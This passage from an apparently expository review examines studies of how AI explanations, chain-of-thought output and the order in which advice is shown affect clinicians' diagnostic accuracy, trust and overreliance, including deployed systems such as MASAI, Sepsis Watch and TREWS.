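Written explanations helped physicians judge how confident to be in their diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

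Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to wrong advice, because their accuracy barely changed when the AI erred. But the physicians were right about 11.5% of the time, so adopting every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 points.

The paper's measure of deference has a related problem. It counts participants as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of getting each case right. If the AI is wrong on two of the 12 cases, the physician has a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both. If it is wrong on three, the chance of missing all three is 69%. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential. The measure also makes less skilled people look more deferential, which may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had performed worse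 before seeing the AI's advice.

### Longer reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

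Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. The gains from the standard answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) with chain of thought and 15 (75%) with the standard prompt. One more correct answer could raise the radiologists' average by at most 5 points, and probably by closer to 3 or 4, because they did not always follow correct advice and would sometimes have solved the case themselves. The extra correct answer could therefore account for about half of the 7.2-point advantage.

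Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and chain of thought kept a significant advantage over the standard answer. Second, they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with chain of thought and 89.6% with the standard answer, which was not a significant difference. They note that the second analysis discards cases where the AI's help mattered more. It also has less data, so it cannot rule out a real benefit of a few points.

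The standard answer also contained some explanation. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the chain of thought, and in the paper's example it links the scan findings to metastatic cancer. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a short explanation with a long one than to comparing answers with and without explanations.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the group that saw the list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the first one listed.

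| Output | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with the standard answer. They also followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the chain of thought contained errors, so they do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. Radiologists given the list of five options did much worse when the diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

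### When persuasion raises average accuracy

An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often will still raise their average accuracy if the AI is right often enough. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured both effects with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 written cases, a student divided 100 percentage points among five diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw the clinical reasons for it. The researchers paid the students according to a rule that rewards honest probabilities. They measured accuracy as the probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis, not the share of cases answered correctly.

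The abstract reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. If p is the proportion of cases that the AI gets right, then

average effect = p × 4.3 − (1 − p) × 4.6

The effect is zero when p = 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6), or about 52%. Explanations raise the average above that point and lower it below. The general rule is

break-even accuracy = loss when wrong / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

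The paper's figures are inconsistent, though. In its main table, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and fell from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong, and the accompanying text gives effects of +6.0 and −4.4 points. At the AI's accuracy of 73.4%, the abstract's figures would produce an average gain of 1.9 points, but the paper reports 3.2, which matches the text. The break-even point, the AI accuracy at which gains and losses cancel out, is therefore probably nearer 42% to 44%.

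The same calculation can be applied to an experiment in which Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 8.6 points and a fall of 14.6 points for a prediction alone.

| Comparison | Effect of the explanation, AI right | Effect of the explanation, AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
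|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, abstract (Khanna and colleagues) | +4.3 points | −4.6 points | 52% |
| Medical students, main table (Khanna and colleagues) | +6.3 points | −4.9 points | 44% |
| Public, written explanation against prediction alone (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | 58% |

The AI in the public experiment was right in 10 of every 12 cases (83%), well above 58%. Written explanations added 2.9 points overall, as the formula predicts.

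Explanations did not help people spot errors in either experiment. Khanna and colleagues used how far each student's probabilities moved to estimate how accurate the student believed the AI to be. Explanations raised this implied accuracy by a similar amount whether the AI was right (from 83.9% to 88.2%) or wrong (from 75.8% to 79.2%).

To see what that does to a diagnosis, take a student who thinks there is a 40% chance of appendicitis before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four options, the student's estimate should rise to

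(0.40 × 0.73) / (0.40 × 0.73 + 0.60 × 0.27 / 4) = 88%

Treating the AI as 88% accurate gives 95% instead. The extra certainty might be enough for a doctor to skip a scan.

The break-even point should not decide on its own whether to show explanations. An AI with an overall accuracy of 73% may be right only 30% of the time for patients with unusual symptoms. With the figures in the main table, explanations would lower diagnostic accuracy for those patients by about 1.5 points, even while raising it across all patients. The break-even point also rises from 44% to 61% if leading a doctor away from a correct diagnosis does twice as much harm as leading a doctor to one does good.

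Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw a probability for each diagnosis did better than those who saw a single recommendation (18.2% against 10.4%). Adding an explanation cut that advantage nearly in half (11.6% against 7.3%). Students who read a good argument for the leading diagnosis may pay less attention to the chance that it is wrong.

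### Kinds of explanation, experience and null results

The effect also depends on what the explanation shows. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 220 physicians received AI advice on X-rays. Some saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical example of the disease the AI had named. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, which was not a significant difference. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with boxes. Since everyone saw an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than none.

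The effect of explanations also depends on the clinician's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also summarises a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. This fits the results for medical students, where those who started with the wrong diagnosis gave the right one 13.8 points more probability when correct advice came with explanations. Less experienced people can learn more from an explanation, but they are also less equipped to resist a bad one.

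Two studies by the same group on melanoma diagnosis show that the benefit for specialists can be small and uneven. Both used explanations that pointed out the features dermatologists look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), with 116 participants, explanations increased clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

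Reviews have found similarly mixed results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or on medical concepts had better results in several studies. The reviewers called the evidence "methodologically fragile" and treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

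Many developers never test how AI explanations affect people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images. Only three of those studies measured how the explanations affected human performance or confidence.

### Explanations that a doctor can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a general account of these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. To benefit from an imperfect AI, a doctor has to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation that doesn't help the doctor check a particular answer can change only how much the doctor trusts the AI in general, so the doctor will follow both right and wrong advice more often, or both less often.

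If software claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can verify the claim by tracing it, which is much easier than solving the maze. The path does not need to show how the software found it. A statement that the software gave most weight to the upper left corner would not help anyone verify the claim, even if it described the software's process perfectly.

Some AI advice is easy for a skilled reader to check. When an AI marks a possible aneurysm, the reader can look at the marked vessel and decide. In the aneurysm study, false marks did not mislead the very experienced readers, but inexperienced readers lacked the skill to check them. When an AI marks nothing on a mammogram, the implication is that there is no cancer anywhere, and checking that means reading the whole image again. This may be why sensitivity fell so far when the AI missed a cancer.

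A risk prediction is even harder to verify, because a doctor cannot use a list of factors to confirm at the bedside that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a year. Fok and Weld think most decisions people make with AI advice are hard to verify whatever the method of explanation, so better methods would not help much.

The argument also applies to the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment, which showed that the biased model relied on bones but not whether the patient had pneumonia. A clinician who distrusted the model would still have had to make the diagnosis unaided. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly favours verifying an AI's output over explaining it.

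In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays alongside AI predictions with textual or visual explanations, or with none. Explanations helped when they were as good as the advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, people tended to agree with the wrong advice. For example, an AI might correctly point out an enlarged heart but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis after seeing the enlarged heart has not checked whether the diagnosis is right.

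People also may not check an explanation even when they can. Physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays could have examined each marked area, but they were right less than a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. The boxes made them quicker to accept both right and wrong advice, possibly because an explanation that is easy to check can seem trustworthy without being checked.

Fok and Weld's condition seems slightly too strict. A doctor who learns that a program did not account for a patient's heart failure has good reason to give its recommended fluid dose less weight, even though this neither verifies nor refutes the dose. Knowing what the AI left out can improve decisions because it helps doctors tell which patients the advice is reliable for. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment received this kind of information as a heat map and made little use of it, though a plain sentence might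 have worked better.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by whether it was a sensible strategy. A physician in the skin disease experiment who was right 11.5% of the time alone, and knew that the AI was right 79% of the time, would do well to follow it whenever they could not check its answer. About one in five of those answers would be wrong, and following each wrong answer would count as overreliance under the usual definition. To show that an explanation caused harm, researchers need to show that it led people to follow the AI when they had better grounds not to.

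### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

One remedy for overly persuasive AI advice is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study in which people often deferred to an AI's mistakes unless the interface used "cognitive forcing" (design features that make users stop and think).

Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction, and showed others the prediction from the start. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy was about the same. But showing the prediction first increased the share of physicians whom the researchers classed as deferential, by as much as 19 percentage points when it came with a written explanation. This measure does not separate deference from low skill, but random assignment should have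 made skill similar in the two groups, so the comparison is more useful than the raw percentages. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction.

A trial with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, gives some support to the opposite order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), adapted GPT-4 to analyse written cases alongside a physician. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also produced a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

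Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored a significant 8.9 points higher than those who got it as a second opinion.

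The AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who followed it more closely would usually have scored better. Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for cases the AI got wrong, where showing physicians its analysis first would be most likely to do harm. When physicians had answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

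The trial also found that when physicians answered first and gave the language model their diagnoses along with the case, the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The software could avoid the problem by completing its own analysis before it receives the physician's.

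Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Showing suggestions first seems to give the AI more influence, as a persuasive explanation does, which helps only when the AI is more likely than the doctor to be right.

Recording a diagnosis before seeing AI advice does not necessarily prevent wrong advice from changing it. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, all the medical students recorded their probabilities before seeing any advice. Those who started with the right diagnosis gave it an average probability of 79.9% before the AI recommended a different one. Afterwards, they gave it an average of 35.7% if the AI gave no reasons and 21.3% if it gave reasons.

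## What clinicians say about AI advice compared with what they do

The diagnostic experiments counted correct answers, but many other studies of explanations ask clinicians for their opinions, such as whether an explanation was useful or made them trust the system more. Questionnaires are cheap to run and work for decisions with no agreed right answer, such as sepsis doses. But a doctor who says that an explanation helped is making a claim about what influenced their decision, and the GPs in Plymouth were often wrong about that.

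*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated AI explanations. About 30 of the studies measured trust and 25 measured usefulness, mostly with fixed-choice questions such as a five-point scale of agreement. Fewer measured how well people performed the task (23) or whether they changed their decisions or agreed with the system (about ten). The reviewers count only two studies of "reliance", which they define as willingness to hand control to the machine, and they categorise changed decisions separately. Most research teams wrote their own questions, which makes trust scores hard to compare between studies.

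*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review of research on medical AI in general, found that researchers measured clinicians' performance much more often than their attitudes. Only five studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so there is little direct evidence on how well clinicians' attitudes predict their behaviour.

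### Ratings and prescriptions

Nagendran and colleagues compared the opinions of 86 intensive care doctors with their behaviour. After four practice cases, each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 of 24 patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctor saw only the clinical data. For others, the screen also showed what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with the program's list of five measurements as an explanation. The researchers compared the doses different doctors chose for the same patient.

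| What the doctors saw besides the clinical data | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The AI advice significantly affected doctors' doses of both drugs, with or without the explanation, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made no detectable difference. These shifts count increases and decreases alike, and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even without any advice, so probably not all of the 90 ml/h is due to the AI.

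The experiment also can't rule out a moderate effect of the explanation. The reported standard deviations for fluid were 83 ml/h without it and 60 ml/h with it. If these describe the spread across the 24 patients, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(83²/24 + 60²/24) = 21 ml/h

The explanation could then have reduced the shift by as much as 47 ml/h or increased it by as much as 37 ml/h.

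Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, with trainees averaging 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

This conclusion is a little unfair to the doctors. As a group, they said the explanations were not much use, and the explanations had no detectable effect on their doses. If an explanation influences nobody, its ratings can't correlate with its influence. Following advice is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a doctor who rejects a bad dose because of the explanation has good reason to rate that explanation 5 out of 5. The results do show that a usefulness rating can't replace a measurement of influence.

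### Ratings and gaze

The same group then ran a more realistic test in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and could then revise the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four safe and two dangerous, with a drug dose that was far too high or too low.

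The screen also showed four explanations. The first described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The third listed the five most important measurements, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the program.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was dangerous. For the explanations, the averages were 75 and 94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

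They attribute the extra looking almost entirely to the recommendation. But 75 and 94 appear to be averages per explanation. If so, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra looks, or more than a quarter.

The design also gave doctors little reason to study the explanations when the advice was dangerous. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or not, so they were unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the dangerous advice. The dangerous doses were extreme enough that a doctor might reject them immediately. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how doctors would use an explanation that did expose a mistake.

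The doctors liked these explanations more than the 86 doctors had liked the earlier list, giving them an average overall rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings did not correlate with how often they looked at any of the four explanations. They rated the past cases only 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as chance would predict for an area of that size, compared with about three times for the list of measurements.

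However, gaze is an imperfect sign of use, so when ratings and gaze disagree, the ratings may still be right. The past cases contained more text and took longer to read, and a doctor may also look at something for a long time because it is confusing. A quick look at a clear chart may be enough to change a dose. People can also look straight at something without noticing it, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla did.

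### Stopping dangerous advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 doctors in the simulation, including those without usable eye-tracking data. The researchers asked each doctor whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for dangerous recommendations includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Of the 76 dangerous recommendations, the doctors would have let about 13 through, or about six if a senior colleague had caught every case referred to them.

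Doctors can say they would stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The doctors' own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after dangerous advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the dangerous doses were much further from what the doctors had first chosen. The weight of advice, which adjusts for that distance, did not differ significantly between dangerous and safe advice.

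Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 from the dangerous advice and 0.04 from the safe advice. If these doctors shifted towards the advice and were typical of all 38, their initial doses were roughly 0.38 and 0.05 away, and they would have moved about a fifth of the way in both cases. Some doctors may therefore have adjusted their dose towards a recommendation that they said they would stop.

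Asking for a second opinion offered some protection against dangerous advice. Doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice and in 57% after they saw dangerous advice, and the doctors most influenced by that advice tended to be the ones who asked. In one of each doctor's two dangerous cases, the "nurse" also argued for the AI's doses. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted advice they had meant to reject. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the study cannot show whether they helped anyone recognise the danger.

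Questions about accepting or stopping advice also miss partial agreement, and a single trust score would reveal little about it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn watched 24 intensive care clinicians make sepsis decisions with an AI. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call "negotiation". A doctor might accept the vasopressor dose but wait for a heart scan before giving the fluid.

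### Trust in wrong advice

Clinicians can trust wrong AI advice less than right advice and still follow it often. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice, but participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

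The ratings and the behaviour do not really conflict. Participants accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, so acceptance fell along with trust. For a typical nurse in the study, the statistical model's estimate of the average rating of wrong advice is about 4.0, the middle of the scale, and it is not surprising that people with middling trust accepted the advice half the time. A study that collected only the ratings could have reported that clinicians trusted wrong advice significantly less, which sounds reassuring, without showing how often they still accepted it.

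Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether each participant was more likely to reject the recommendations they trusted less. The acceptance rate may not apply to doctors in practice, because most participants were nurses from a paid online panel, nobody checked their credentials, and more than half of the advice was wrong.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied physicians who could have discovered an AI's mistake from experience. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after each decision.

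Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Following the AI also limited what they could learn, because a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison.

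Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its classification significantly more than those who rated it less reliable. General attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used an ineffective drug, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when a physician knows nothing else about a disease. This is a better justification for the early decisions than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Neither experiment included explanations.

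In a larger study, trust ratings did predict behaviour, though weakly. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin images before and after seeing AI advice that was right for 19 of them. Those who reported more trust in the AI gave its advice more weight, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in that weight (a correlation of about 0.24). The more trusting dermatologists were also more likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right and to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong, so a high trust score was not clearly good or bad.

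The smaller studies could easily have missed a correlation of this size. If each doctor counts as one data point, a study of 86 doctors would miss it about 40% of the time, and a study of 19 would miss it about 83% of the time. Overall, a weak link between what clinicians say about AI and what they do with its advice fits the evidence better than no link.

### What clinicians ask for, and how far to listen

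In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 79% said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust in it. The same percentage regarded overreliance as a risk to patients. An explanation that raises trust without helping clinicians check the advice could satisfy them and still make overreliance more likely.

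Clinicians who read electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, were less interested in explanations. Most of those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) said they did not need to know how an algorithm reached its answer if it was accurate enough. One, describing the amount of information in clinical practice, said, "I actually want to know less". Some compared their own judgment to a black box, because after long experience they relied partly on instinct.

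Other clinicians want to know about the system as a whole rather than the reasons for one answer. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how much there was, and which patients the developers had included or left out. This information would help a doctor decide whether the advice applies to an unusual patient, whereas a list of that patient's abnormal results would not.

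Stated preferences are most useful for questions about adoption. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 16 of 20 clinicians said they would not use a tool unless it had a simple interface and worked with their existing records. Nine said a rationale would give them more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. People do not always predict their own behaviour well, but developers would be unwise to ignore such widely shared requirements.

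Clinicians' opinions also help designers find confusing displays. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) reports that perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual, and suggested colour-coding its branches. Similarly, the rating of 1.4 for past cases in the simulation is a good reason to redesign that panel, regardless of where the doctors looked.

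Complaints about an explanation's content need more investigation. Several of the 86 intensive care doctors said that the measurements in the AI Clinician's explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. The program may have found a pattern that doctors do not know about, it may have learned something irrelevant, or the explanation may have misrepresented how the program worked. Developers can find out which by testing the program, but not by asking more doctors.

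Choosing explanations by their ratings is risky mainly because clinicians tend to prefer what they already expect. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also found studies that linked explanations matching users' expectations to higher trust and perceived usefulness. In the invented sepsis case, doctors would probably have rated the panel that listed low blood pressure and high lactate above an accurate one that named the referring ward.

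## Studies of AI systems in use in hospitals and clinics

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases, stored images or a mannequin. In a working hospital, clinicians have other patients waiting, and a wrong decision can harm someone. Studies of systems in use can show whether the software improves care, but they are worse at showing why, because hospitals usually introduce new software, training and routines at the same time.

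### Systems that gave few reasons or none

The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University explains. Like a heat map, these marks show radiologists where to look but don't explain why an area was marked.

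The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

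Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference, and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs some care, because

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detection alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, this is unlikely for most of them, because they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not spread to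 the lymph nodes.

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The laboratory studies had raised concerns about this arrangement, since readers detected far fewer cancers when an AI failed to mark them. That may have happened in Sweden too, but the gains at least offset any cancers missed this way.

The trial did not isolate the effect of the marks, because women in the AI group also differed from the others in how many radiologists read their mammograms and whether those radiologists saw a score. The score alone might have produced most of the benefit by prompting a closer look at the riskiest mammograms.

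Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, gave no reasons for its scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it and brought it into the emergency department. Every hour, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and an iPad app showed patients above 60% in red. A trained nurse watched the app and phoned the emergency doctor about each patient shown in red. The doctor, who never saw the app, decided whether to treat.

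The developers did not try to explain individual scores, partly because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis. They tested the model on the hospital's own patients, ran it silently for three months before launch, and discussed its successes and failures at staff meetings. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label. It listed the source of the data and the model's accuracy, warned against using the model in intensive care without further testing, and stated that the model gave no reasons for a high score. Clinicians in the interviews described earlier asked for similar information about a system as a whole.

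The nurses began opening a patient's record before they called the doctor, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. A nurse might report that the patient's blood pressure was falling and lactate was high without knowing whether either had raised the score. The justification therefore came from the nurse rather than the algorithm. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even though model outputs do not, and that connecting the two takes considerable work.

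A weakness of the nurse's search, though, is that someone looking for signs of infection in a sick patient's record will often find some. Only about one in five patients above the threshold had or developed sepsis, so the doctor had to identify the false alarms through their own assessment.

The evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care is much weaker than the evidence from MASAI. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed it, states that the hospital doubled its compliance with a three-hour sepsis treatment standard after the launch in November 2018. This before-and-after comparison measures whether staff completed the recommended steps, not whether patients survived. Duke's clinicians thought most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so the app tracked each patient's treatment until it was complete. Follow-up by a nurse with a checklist may have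 contributed as much to the improvement as the neural network.

### Systems that gave reasons

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, offers explanations in the form of measures of feature importance, which were included on its page in the medical record. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used it at a community hospital. The clinicians had little time for these features and did not think that understanding the logic behind an alert would change their decisions. Some wrongly believed that the program only checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They trusted it because of their experience with it, recommendations from colleagues, and studies of its accuracy.

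These are clinicians' statements about what influenced them, so the doubts raised by the Plymouth GPs apply here too. Clinicians' use of TREWS is better evidence. Across five hospitals, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%. But nobody measured the response to TREWS without the explanations, so these figures don't show whether the explanations helped.

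After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before issuing an alert, which may have made explanations less necessary. A doctor at the bedside could then usually find something to confirm or contradict the alert. An earlier warning might have saved time but would have been harder to check.

Adams and colleagues published the best-known results for TREWS in 2022. According to Physician's Weekly, they analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system identified before antibiotic treatment began. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

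Every patient in the comparison had TREWS, so the result does not show the effect of installing it. Also, no one assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Doctors probably confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is typical and the ward is well staffed, and such patients might do better anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the medical record.

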